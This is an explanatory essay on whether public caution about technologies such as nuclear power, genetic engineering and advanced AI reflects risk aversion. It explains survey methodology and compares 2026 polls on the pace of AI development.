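# How Cautious the Public Is About Transformative Technology: What Surveys Show

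## What risk aversion is and what a survey can measure

A transformative technology is one that could change life across whole societies, for good or ill. Nuclear power is an older example, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the current one. In September 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too quickly. Labow (2026) reported the figure in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* for AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC. People who favour slower development often cite such figures as evidence that the public wants caution. Some go further and say the public is averse to risk.

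Caution means support for slower, more regulated or halted development, whatever the reason. Risk aversion, which has an exact meaning in economics, is one possible reason, but a question about the pace of a technology does not measure it.

### Risk aversion and the things it resembles

Suppose a person can choose between a sure $50 and a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. The flip has an expected value (the average payoff over many flips) of 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50, the same as the sure payment. A person who prefers the sure $50 is risk averse, one who is indifferent is risk neutral, and one who prefers the flip is risk seeking. We can measure how risk averse someone is by lowering the sure payment until she is indifferent. If that happens at $40, she is willing to give up $10 of expected value to avoid the gamble.

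Turning down a bad bet doesn't show that someone is risk-averse. If a coin flip is worth $50 on average but costs $60 to play, a risk-neutral person will refuse it too. Risk-averse people also accept some gambles. Someone who values the same flip at $40 would still choose it over a sure $30. The economist David Friedman complains in *Why Risk Aversion Isn't* that the term sounds self-explanatory but isn't, and that people inside the field misunderstand it as well as outsiders.

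Economists usually explain risk aversion by saying that each extra dollar matters less to a person than the one before. Rabin and Thaler (2001), in *Anomalies*, argued that this cannot explain most cases, because anyone it made noticeably averse to risk over moderate stakes would have to be absurdly averse over very large ones. O'Donoghue and Somerville (2018), in *Modeling Risk Aversion in Economics*, pointed out that the basic intuition behind risk aversion does not depend on that theory, and described other models that capture it. The coin-flip definition describes a choice without specifying its cause.

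One possible cause is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Suppose a man counts every dollar lost as two, and someone offers him a coin flip that wins him $150 or loses him $100. He values it at 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 200 = −25 and refuses. Now suppose he starts $100 poorer and must choose between a sure $100 and a flip that pays $250 or nothing. The amounts he could end up with are the same as before, but none of the outcomes is now a loss, so he values the flip at 125, more than the sure 100, and takes it. His choice depends on what he sees as his starting point. With a new technology, that is usually life as it is now, so people would count the possible harms as losses but the forgone benefits only as missed gains.

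People also tend to dislike unknown probabilities, which economists call ambiguity aversion. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of red and black. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, although they have no reason to think either colour is more likely in the second. Advanced AI doesn't have known odds as a coin flip does, so a respondent who wants it slowed may mind not knowing the odds more than the risk itself.

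Risk perception differs from risk aversion. It is how likely and how bad a person believes a harm to be, and pollsters measure it fairly often. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 57% of American adults rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high, and 25% rated its benefits that way. The word "high" has no number attached, so one person who chose it may have had a 5% chance of disaster in mind and another a 60% chance of something milder. They also had different harms in mind. When Pew asked those who saw high risks for their main reason, 27% cited AI eroding human abilities and connections, 18% cited its effect on accurate information, and 17% cited concerns about whether people can control it.

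Even in careful experiments, differences in how people perceive risk can look like differences in their attitude toward it. In *Cross-Cultural Differences in Risk Perception*, Weber and Hsee (1998) asked people in China, the United States, Germany and Poland what they would pay for risky financial options. By the usual economic measure, the Chinese respondents were significantly less risk averse than the Americans. Weber and Hsee attributed this to the groups disagreeing about how risky the options were, since their attitudes to the risk they perceived were similar. *Perceived risk attitudes* (1997) found something similar within individuals. Across two series of decisions, investors' choices shifted with their perception of risk, while most of them kept the same preference for perceived risk. Both studies concern personal financial choices, so applying them to a whole society's choice about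 a technology is a stretch. Still, if the prices people would pay for financial options can reflect perceived risk rather than attitude toward it, a survey answer of "too fast" surely can too.

### Two respondents with the same answer

Suppose that fast development of some technology will either raise a household's yearly income by $20,000 or cut it by $30,000, while slow development will raise it by $10,000 for certain. Money stands in here for whatever people care about. A pollster asks Ruth and Martin which pace they prefer, and both say "slow down".

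Ruth is risk neutral and puts the chance of the bad outcome at 40%, so fast development is worth 0.6 × $20,000 − 0.4 × $30,000 = $0 to her on average. The slow path is worth $10,000, so she chooses it, as any risk-neutral person with her beliefs would.

Martin puts the chance of danger at 10%. For him the average is 0.9 × $20,000 − 0.1 × $30,000 = $15,000, which is $5,000 more than the slow path. He still chooses the slow path. Unlike Ruth, he is risk averse, which means he prefers a certain $10,000 to a gamble worth more on average.

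Risk tolerance, the last of the terms, is the highest probability of a stated harm that a person says they would accept for a stated benefit. Ruth would switch to fast development once the chance of the bad outcome fell below 20%, the point at which the two paths are worth the same on average. Martin's threshold must be below 10%; suppose it is 5%. Their shared answer shows only that each of them perceives more risk than they tolerate.

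The difference matters to anyone who acts on the answer. Good evidence that the true chance of harm is 10% would persuade Ruth to support fast development but wouldn't change Martin's mind. Insurance that halved the possible loss to $15,000 might well satisfy Martin, because the worst case is what worries him. Ruth would still say "slow down", because the insurance would raise the average value she expects from fast development to only $6,000, which is still less than $10,000.

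A poll on the pace of AI development cannot distinguish people who think harm is likely from people who would object even if it were unlikely. To do that, a pollster would have to ask at least how likely people think the harm is and how likely it would have to be before they objected. Even then, some respondents would fit neither description. In the *Los Angeles Times* story *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Associated Press reporters spoke to two people who were not obviously weighing risks against benefits: a truck driver whose main concern was losing his job, and a teacher who wanted children protected and was angry that nobody was regulating the companies.

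### How a survey works

Whether respondents' answers hold for anyone else depends on how the pollster recruited them.

Every survey has a target population, the people its results are meant to describe. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) defines this population as adults who live in the United States outside institutions, which excludes children, prisoners and residents of nursing homes. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* is based on interviews with 1,001 registered voters in December 2025. Registered voters are a narrower group than all adults, and readers can miss the difference when a headline refers to "Americans".

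In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026), which covers a July 2026 poll, describes how the centre approximates this. NORC draws households at random from a list that covers about 97% of American households, then contacts them by mail, email, telephone and in person to recruit them to a standing panel. For each poll, it draws panel members at random. The list's gaps include people whose only address is a post office box and some newly built homes.

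In an opt-in panel, people sign up to answer surveys, and the pollster then adjusts the results to resemble the population. For Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a market research company surveyed 5,154 adults online in the summer of 2026 without a probability sample, using quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region. Pew's survey that September had almost as many respondents, 5,193, but Pew knows each panelist's chance of selection and can calculate how far off the result might be through chance alone. Nobody knows those chances for volunteers, so the same calculation isn't possible for an opt-in panel, however large it is.

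Both kinds of survey need weighting, which makes some respondents count for more than others. Suppose under-30s make up 20% of a population but only 10% of respondents. The pollster counts each of them as two people and each older respondent as about 0.89 of a person. If 80% of under-30s and 60% of older respondents say "too fast", the raw result is 62% and the weighted result is 64%. AP-NORC weighted its July poll by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

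Then there is the margin of error. For a simple random sample it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of respondents who gave an answer, n is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. It is widest when p is one half. With 1,000 respondents that gives 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) ≈ 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way. If a pollster drew sample after sample in the same manner, the range from 3 points below the result to 3 points above it would contain the population's true figure about 95 times in 100. Because n sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many interviews.

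Real margins are usually wider than the formula for a simple random sample gives, because weighting makes a sample behave like a smaller one. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) had 1,036 respondents and a margin of 4.1 points, where the formula gives 3.0. Its interviews carried about as much information as 570 from a simple random sample. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults, gives a design effect of 1.68, which is the factor by which the survey's design and weighting increase the variance. This widens the margin from about 2.7 points to about 3.5. Fox News states 3 points for its 1,001 voters, which is what the formula gives, so its figure probably leaves out the effect of weighting. Margins are wider for subgroups because they contain fewer people. In AP-NORC's September poll of 2,140 adults (2026), the margin was 2.9 points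 for the full sample but 6.6 for the 405 respondents who leaned towards neither main party.

### What the margin leaves out

A margin of error of 2.9 points matters little for a result of 64%. The more serious errors are those the margin leaves out, because it accounts only for chance in who gets sampled. AP-NORC warns in its methodology statement that sampling error is one of many potential sources of error, and Fox News adds that question wording and order can influence results.

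Coverage error is the easiest to put a limit on. If 64% of adults on a list hold a view, and the list misses 3% of the population, the true figure would still be 62% even if every missing person disagreed. Nonresponse leaves much more room for error. In the July poll, 24.9% of the sampled households joined the panel and 29.7% of the panel members invited completed the survey, for a cumulative response rate of 7.4%. Pew's is 3%. The same worst-case arithmetic, applied to the 93% who never answered, would allow almost any result. Pollsters therefore assume that people who answer think much like nonrespondents of the same age, education and so on. That may be close enough to true on most topics, but there is a particular reason to doubt it on AI, since 1,112 of AP-NORC's 1,165 respondents in July answered online, and people at ease with online surveys may also be more at ease with AI. If so,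 the polls would understate caution.

Interviewing more people does not reduce wording errors, because every respondent hears the same question. On some questions, AP-NORC reverses the order of the answers for half the sample so that any pull towards the first answer cancels out. There is no comparable method for deciding which answers to offer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that when Pew offered "not sure" in February 2026, 16% chose it and 2% said AI was advancing too slowly. In AP-NORC's September poll, nearly everyone chose a pace, and 8% said "too slowly". The dates and panels also differ, so the answer options may not account for the whole gap.

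### From an answer to a policy claim

A survey in which 64% said "too quickly" shows that "the public wants AI slowed down" only if three conditions hold. First, the question has to measure what the claim is about. A judgement about pace is neither a probability estimate nor an attitude to gambles. Second, the sample has to resemble its target population in the opinion at issue, as well as in age and education. Third, that population has to be the group the claim is about. A sample of American adults includes no children and nobody abroad, though a decision about AI may affect both.

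The last step is to infer what people want done from what they think. In Ipsos' *Americans think they need to keep up with AI*, 66% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and 76% thought people just need to keep up with it, so at least 42% must have agreed with both. Some of them may want a law to slow AI down and think they should learn to use it in the meantime. Others may think no one can control the pace. To find out which, a pollster would have to ask who should slow AI down, by how much, and what respondents would give up for it.

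## What people accepted from earlier technologies

Since the 1960s, researchers have studied how much risk people will accept in exchange for a technology's benefits. Some infer preferences from people's actual choices (revealed preferences), while others ask people what they would choose (stated preferences). The two methods give different answers about whether people were content with the risks they already lived with.

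### Reading preferences from accident records

The engineer Chauncey Starr introduced the revealed-preference method in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). As Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein explain in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, he assumed that society had already found, by trial and error, a nearly optimal balance of risk and benefit for any established activity. On that assumption, planners can infer how much risk people find acceptable from accident statistics for driving or flying, without a survey, and hold a new technology to the same standard.

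For each activity, Starr estimated the risk of death and put a dollar value on the benefit. For mining, he compared accident rates with wages. For electricity, he estimated that Americans would lose about $1,000 of income per person a year without it. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities such as skiing as from involuntary hazards such as food preservatives. The risk they accepted also seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so they would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He suggested that people judge risks against the death rate from disease, because the risk of some very common activities had levelled off near that rate.

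Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted Starr's data and could not reproduce his finding that accepted risk rises with the cube of the benefit. In their best-fitting curves, risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about six for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would therefore multiply the accepted risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and 64 for involuntary ones. Starr had drawn the involuntary curve through only four points, and the position of one of them, natural hazards, was arbitrary because it had no benefit figure. The refitted curves also cross, so no single ratio such as 1,000 separates them.

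The mining result depended on Starr's choice to count the whole wage as the benefit, although a miner would earn something even for safe work. Suppose safe work pays $2 an hour and two mines pay $3 and $4. The second mine's wage is 4/3 of the first's, and the cube of 4/3 is about 2.4. But its extra pay for danger is twice as high. If the second mine is a little over twice as dangerous, a straight line based on extra pay fits nearly as well as a cube based on the whole wage. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 from the actual wages, they got an essentially straight line.

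Even a perfect curve would not show which risks people had agreed to take. Accident records show how dangerous an activity was, but people decide based on how dangerous they think it is. A man who started smoking before he was told it caused cancer did not accept a high risk of cancer, and a commuter with no bus to take will drive however high the road death rate is. Starr attached caveats to his results, but Otway and Cohen complained that others were citing the results as if they were laws of behaviour.

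### Asking people directly

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues instead asked people directly what risks they would accept. The 76 participants were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their husbands. Each considered 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. One group rated how much each item benefited society and another rated the risk of dying from it. Both groups gave the lowest item a 10 and scaled the others against it. Everyone then said whether each item's risk was acceptable. If the risk was too high, they said how many times safer the item would have to be, and if it could be higher, how many times riskier.

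The researchers calculated an acceptable risk level for each item by dividing its perceived risk by how many times safer people wanted it to be. If people rated a technology's risk at 60 and wanted it three times safer, its acceptable level was 20. This comes close to measuring risk tolerance, but the ratings are not probabilities.

Participants wanted the item made safer in half of their judgements, found the risk acceptable in 40% and thought it could be higher in 10%. This counts against Starr's starting assumption that society has already struck the right balance between risk and benefit. The results gave more support to his claim that people accept more risk in return for more benefit. Existing risks bore little relation to perceived benefits, but the levels of risk that participants judged acceptable did rise with benefit. The link was weak, with a correlation of 0.42 among people who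 had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits, so benefit accounted for at most 18% of the variation. Slovic and colleagues concluded from this and later studies that voluntariness was only one of several influences, along with familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe.

A defender of Starr could reply that people give up nothing by asking for more safety on a questionnaire. The instructions warned participants that safety improvements have costs, but didn't specify them for any particular item. A driver who wants cars to be eight times safer may still vote against a lower speed limit. So the finding that people were dissatisfied is more reliable than any of the specific risk levels they called acceptable.

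### Dread and unfamiliarity

Participants also rated every item on nine characteristics, such as how new the risk was, how far a person could control it and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers. Many of these ratings were correlated. For example, when participants rated a risk as voluntary, they usually also rated it as controllable and well understood. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated ratings, and found that two dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation.

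Later work named these two factors "dread" and "unknown". A risk scores high on dread if people see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level. It scores high on unknown if it seems new, its effects are delayed or hard to observe, and neither scientists nor the people exposed understand it well. Dread predicted opinion better. The more dread a hazard evoked, the riskier lay people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated, whereas experts' ratings mostly followed annual deaths.

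Nuclear power sat near the extreme on both dimensions. In *Rating the Risks*, League members and students ranked it the riskiest of 30 items, members of a local club ranked it eighth, and experts rated it much lower. The lay groups did not think it killed many people in a normal year. But when asked about a disastrous year, almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths, and over 25% implied 100,000. An official reactor safety study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. The comparison is a little unfair to the respondents, who may have also been counting later deaths from cancer. Still, people who expected 100,000 deaths in a disastrous year could oppose a reactor without being risk averse.

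Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. The ranking of the risks had hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.83), and two similar dimensions emerged. Nuclear power had apparently become more familiar over the 35 years between the studies, falling from an outlier on the unknown dimension to tenth of the 30 items. But on average, participants still dreaded it more than anything else on the list, rated only handguns as riskier, and wanted it to be about two and a half times safer.

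Some of the 1978 results did not replicate. Participants now found 66% of the risks acceptable, and acceptable risk no longer rose with benefit. Other things equal, they gave higher risk ratings to items whose dangers were well known to the people exposed, which does not fit the view that people mainly fear what they don't understand. Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that both samples are too small for a precise comparison. The participants also differed, since the League's members were liberal and environmentally minded and may have been quicker to call a risk too high.

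Most of these studies also average everyone's ratings before comparing hazards, a weakness that a larger sample of the same kind would not fix. This method can show why people on the whole fear reactors more than bicycles, but not why one person fears reactors more than her neighbour does. One study that did look at individuals found that some people saw certain activities as both risky and beneficial, while others thought that anything highly beneficial must also be safe.

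### Group values as a rival explanation

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected in 1982 that this research ignored the social processes that decide which dangers a society fears. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and others later developed their idea into the theory of cultural cognition, which holds that people tend to adopt beliefs about risk that fit their groups' values. On this view, because admitting that industry is dangerous would justify restricting it, people who prize free markets and respect established authority will doubt the danger, while people with egalitarian and communal values will believe in it more readily.

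Kahan, Braman, Slovic and colleagues (2009) tested this on nanotechnology, which most of their American respondents knew little about. When people with opposed values read the same balanced information about risks and benefits, their views moved apart. Slovic's co-authorship suggests that the two accounts are compatible, since people could dread what their group has taught them to dread.

Nuclear power fits the theory only in part. In Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025), 69% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats favoured more plants. That 17-point gap is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is much smaller than the 52-point gap between the parties on offshore drilling. The gap between men (74%) and women (44%) was larger than the party gap and appeared within both parties, so party loyalty cannot explain it. Support had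 also risen by about the same amount in each party since 2020. Politicians in both parties now back nuclear power and voters may be following them, but in that case the theory explains the rise only after the leaders have moved.

### Nuclear power since the accidents

If the public were cautious about powerful technologies in general, we would expect opposition to nuclear power to have been fairly steady, with jumps after accidents. Accidents did matter. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania caused no immediate deaths, but it damaged the whole American nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggested that people treat such an event as information about what else might go wrong, so their reaction can be far out of proportion to the number killed.

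Reactions to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident differed between Japan and the United States. In Japan, support for nuclear power fell from 62% to 39%, according to WIN-Gallup International, a network of polling firms that asked people for their views before and after the accident. American support was 57% both just before the accident and a year later.

American opinion on nuclear power has changed at other times too. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* puts support at 61% in March 2025, one point below the 2010 record. Support had fallen to 44% in 2016, when there was no new accident to explain the drop but energy was unusually cheap. Pew found a similar recovery, from 43% in favour of more plants in 2020 to 59% in 2025. In the newest survey, Gallup (2026), 46% wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, up from 32% in 2019. So Americans' caution about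 nuclear power is not fixed, and support can shift by more than 15 points within a decade.

One explanation is that people now see more to gain. When Pew asked supporters for their main reason, 40% said that nuclear power is clean or low in carbon and 13% said it is safe. Bisconti (2026), a nuclear polling firm, found more support among people who considered energy a serious problem. However, 87% of its respondents thought nuclear energy would be important in meeting the country's energy needs, and that share has stayed much the same while support rose and fell, so a general belief that nuclear power is needed can't by itself explain the changes in support.

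People may also have come to see nuclear power as less risky. ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026) reports that worries about health, safety and waste have generally eased since 2018, while cost remains a concern. The group campaigns on climate, and its main question mentions affordable power and pairs nuclear with wind and solar, so its finding that 81% call nuclear important is not comparable with Gallup's figures. The trend in worries is more informative than that figure. Such polls cannot establish whether hopes or fears changed first, because people who come to like a technology for its benefits may also start to think it safer.

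Opposition to nuclear plants is stronger when the plant would be nearby. In March 2026, 53% of Americans opposed building one in their own area and 45% were in favour. In 2001, 63% were opposed and 34% in favour. Women were again much less willing than men in 2026, with 31% of women and 60% of men in favour, according to Gallup's breakdown. In Britain, Eland Cables' *Britons favour nuclear over solar and wind as future energy source* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,142 adults, 47% of whom supported nuclear power stations in general and 38% a local one. A person can consistently support nuclear power and oppose a local plant, because those who live nearby bear most of the danger and disruption while the electricity goes to everyone.

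Support for nuclear power in Poland and Estonia is hard to explain by familiarity, because neither country has ever had a working nuclear power station. Diena.lt's *Apklausa* reports a late-2025 survey of 2,000 Poles in which about 80% did not object to a plant near their homes and 94% thought one would make the country's energy supply more secure. The Polish government's official for energy infrastructure, who presented the results, said national support had been above 90% since 2023. In Estonian World's *Poll* (2026), 71% of Estonians backed preparations for a plant and 17% were opposed. A company that promotes nuclear energy paid for the Estonian survey, and the Polish figures came from a government that wants to build a plant, so both may overstate support. However, the bias would have to be very large for a majority in either country to be opposed.

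### Genes and sunlight

Genetically modified food has been on sale since the 1990s, and people remain wary of it. In Pew surveys in 20 countries and territories in 2019 and 2020, a median of 48% said such food was unsafe to eat and 13% said it was safe. Many of the rest said they did not know enough to judge. Gaskell and colleagues (2004), in *GM Foods and the Misperception of Risk Perception*, argued from European survey data that many people rejected the food more because they saw no benefit in it than because they thought it very dangerous. That would explain the reaction to the early crops, which mostly made weed and pest control easier for farmers and gave shoppers no noticeable benefit.

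Pew's questions about editing a baby's genes, in the same surveys, come closer to a test because only the purpose of the technique changes. A median of 70% thought it appropriate for treating a serious disease the baby would have at birth, but only 14% thought so for making the baby more intelligent. If people objected mainly to an unfamiliar and irreversible procedure, they should have objected in both cases. Benefit probably doesn't explain the whole difference either, since many people think there is something wrong with designing a child even if it could be done safely.

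Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for instance by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. Hardly anyone has experience of it, and an error could affect the whole world, so it should score high on both unfamiliarity and dread. Baum and colleagues (2024) surveyed 30,284 people in 30 countries about this and other climate interventions, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air. People in the poorer countries of the Global South expected more benefit from these technologies and supported them more than people in richer countries did. Baum and colleagues linked the difference to people in the Global South being younger, feeling more urgency about climate change and being more exposed to its effects.

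The same publics were also more concerned that the technologies would weaken efforts to cut emissions, and that solar geoengineering would divide its risks unfairly between rich and poor countries. So unawareness of the dangers can't explain their greater support. For someone who already expects severe harm from a warming climate, leaving things as they are is also risky. However, the survey ran online, and online surveys in poorer countries tend to leave out older and rural people, some of whom have the most to lose whether or not the technologies are used.

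Trust is harder to assess, since few of these polls measured it alongside support. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, found that people who trusted the authorities responsible for a hazard saw less risk and more benefit in it, but only when they knew little about the hazard. If that holds generally, trust should matter most for a new technology and less as people learn about it. The nuclear polls give only indirect evidence of trust. In Estonia, 78% said the state should own a significant share of the company that builds and runs the plant, but they may trust the state to keep the plant safe, distrust private companies, or want the public to get some of the profit.

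## What polls find about the pace of AI

Pollsters often ask Americans how fast AI should develop, whereas with nuclear power they usually ask whether people favour it. In 2023, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. According to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In a 2025 poll by the news site Axios and the polling firm Harris, 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23% wanted rapid progress despite possible errors, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025).

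In 2026 several pollsters asked more directly whether AI was moving too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February. YouGov asked in three of its regular polls for *The Economist*. The first was in early May (The Economist/YouGov, 2026, gives the exact question), and the others began on 29 May (YouGov, 2026) and 25 July (YouGov, 2026). AP-NORC asked in late September.

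| Date | Pollster and sponsor | Sample | Question (exact wording in quotation marks) | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute | 1,001 Americans | Slow AI development down or speed it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up | Vox |
| 2025 | Harris for Axios | US public | Get AI right even if slower, or advance rapidly despite errors | 77% get it right, 23% advance rapidly | The Daily Beast |
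| 17–23 Feb 2026 | Pew, for itself | 5,119 adults, probability panel | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure | Pew Research Center |
| 9–11 May 2026 | YouGov for *The Economist* | 1,549 adult citizens, opt-in panel | "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" | 71% too fast, 27% right pace, 2% too slowly | The Economist/YouGov |
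| 29 May–1 June 2026 | YouGov for *The Economist* | 1,604 adult citizens, opt-in panel | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 65% too quickly, 22% right pace, 1% too slowly | YouGov |
| 25–27 July 2026 | YouGov for *The Economist* | 1,559 adult citizens, opt-in panel | As in the previous poll | 63% too quickly, 24% right pace, 2% too slowly | YouGov |
| 24–28 Sept 2026 | AP-NORC, for itself | 2,140 adults, probability panel | AI technology in the US is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too quickly, about a quarter right pace, 8% too slowly | Labow |

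In the five polls from 2026, between 63% and 71% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast, and at most 8% thought it was moving too slowly. Some of the spread probably comes from the answer options. The early May poll had no "not sure" option, and 71% chose "too fast". In the next two YouGov polls, 11% or 12% gave none of the three answers. Leaving them out raises the "too fast" share to 74% in the first of these polls and 71% in the second. The same adjustment raises Pew's figure to 75%.

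AP-NORC's 64% then looks low, because nearly everyone in that poll chose a pace. The date, the panel or the reference to AI "in the U.S." could each explain the difference. The results from 2023 and 2025 are even harder to compare with the others. In the Axios Harris poll, choosing speed meant accepting errors, which probably made the slower option more attractive.

### Worry, pace, regulation and halts

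News stories often conflate worry about AI, the belief that it is moving too fast, support for regulation, and support for a halt. People can have any one of these attitudes without the others. A father may worry about how AI is affecting his children's schooling but think a slower pace would make no difference. An engineer may want the government to test every new model but not mind how fast the models improve.

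The share of people who say they are worried about AI depends on how the question is asked. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, 80% were concerned about AI, but only 38% were "very concerned". About a week later, YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 adult citizens a list of words and let them tick any that described how they felt about advances in AI. Only 47% ticked "concerned", while 54% ticked "cautious". The Quinnipiac poll also found that 35% were excited about AI, so at least 15% must have been both excited and concerned.

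People also worry more about society than about themselves. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the polling firm Ipsos, in which 57% called AI bad for society and 49% called it bad for them personally.

Many people think AI is moving too fast but do not expect it to turn out badly. In the early May poll for *The Economist*, 71% said AI was moving too fast and 51% were pessimistic about its long-term impact on society, so at least 20% thought it was moving too fast without being pessimistic. Fewer people hold the most extreme fears. In the poll that began on 29 May, YouGov asked whether people agreed with a claim by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI far smarter than humans would kill us all, whoever built it. Only 22% agreed, while 65% thought AI was advancing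 too quickly, so at least 43% thought it was advancing too quickly without agreeing with Yudkowsky.

In a Quinnipiac poll, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected. This doesn't tell us whether they approved of the pace, because a person pleasantly surprised by AI's progress would give the same answer as one alarmed by it.

Support for more regulation is also more common than pessimism about AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of June and July 2026, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 39% expected AI's impact on the country over the next ten years to be negative, so at least 28% wanted more regulation without expecting a bad outcome overall. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% thought the government was not doing enough. Neither question measures how much more regulation people want, so someone who would be satisfied with labels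 on AI-generated videos counts the same as someone who wants to require companies to get a licence before they train a model.

Public support for halting AI depends on what would be halted. Very few Americans want to stop AI completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), but many would rule out its most advanced forms. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported that 63% of voters in a second AI Policy Institute poll, from September 2023, thought regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Someone can consistently want chatbots and AI-designed medicines but oppose building superintelligence.

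### The Future of Life Institute survey

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published a survey in October 2025 with more detailed questions about holding AI back. The consulting firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October. Neither Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) nor FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) names a funder, but FLI presumably paid for the survey, and it had an interest in the result. FLI called the public's preference for independent oversight a clear mandate for policymakers, although it encouraged independent researchers to run more studies of this kind.

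Bryson Gillette reached people online, through text messages and a panel. The firm says it selected all of them randomly but does not name the list it drew them from, so it is unclear whether this was a probability sample. Its 2.2-point margin of error matches the formula for a simple random sample, which suggests that the figure does not account for weighting.

Respondents read a description of each technology before judging it. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that can pursue complex goals and match skilled human experts at a wide range of tasks. Examples included running a research project from start to finish, diagnosing patients as well as a specialist does, and drafting binding contracts. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that far exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. These systems could invent new technologies, outmanoeuvre human organisations and design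 even better AI.

Both descriptions mentioned that supporters and critics disagreed about whether to build the technology. In the second, respondents also read that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. Reading this may have made them more willing to hold superhuman AI back.

For each technology, the options included never developing it, developing it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable, developing it through normal business processes, and developing it as quickly as possible. Bryson Gillette classed people who chose either of the first two as "not bought in" and those who chose either of the last two as "bought in", with an "ambiguous" group in between.

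| How it should be developed | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only once it is safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

FLI's headline figure of 64% for superhuman AI combines the first two rows, adding the 30% who wanted a permanent ban to the 34% who would welcome the technology after a convincing safety test. The survey did not settle what the second group would accept as proof of safety. If they would trust a panel of scientists, the halt might be short, but if they demanded certainty, it would be permanent in practice. The 17% in the bottom row for expert-level AI is uncertain, because Bryson Gillette's own summary puts that group at just under one in ten.

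Respondents also said whether they supported or opposed several approaches to developing advanced AI. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and about as many people wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals, with extensive testing before release. An immediate pause until the technology is proven safe had 64% support. The figure for superhuman AI is also 64%, but it comes from a different question and the match is a coincidence.

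People could support any number of these approaches, and many supported ones that are hard to combine. The pause had 64% support and "regulation like software" had more, so at least 28% of respondents must have supported both. Software faces much lighter rules than medicines do, and it is difficult to see how a government could regulate AI that lightly and also stop its development. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. Respondents seem to have agreed with much of what they read, so the question that made them choose a single position is better evidence than the 73% or the figure for a pause.

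Most respondents wanted to hold expert-level AI back even though they saw benefits in it. When asked about reasons to develop it, 83% thought that curing diseases was a good one. The most widely accepted reason against it, at 64%, was the risk of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways.

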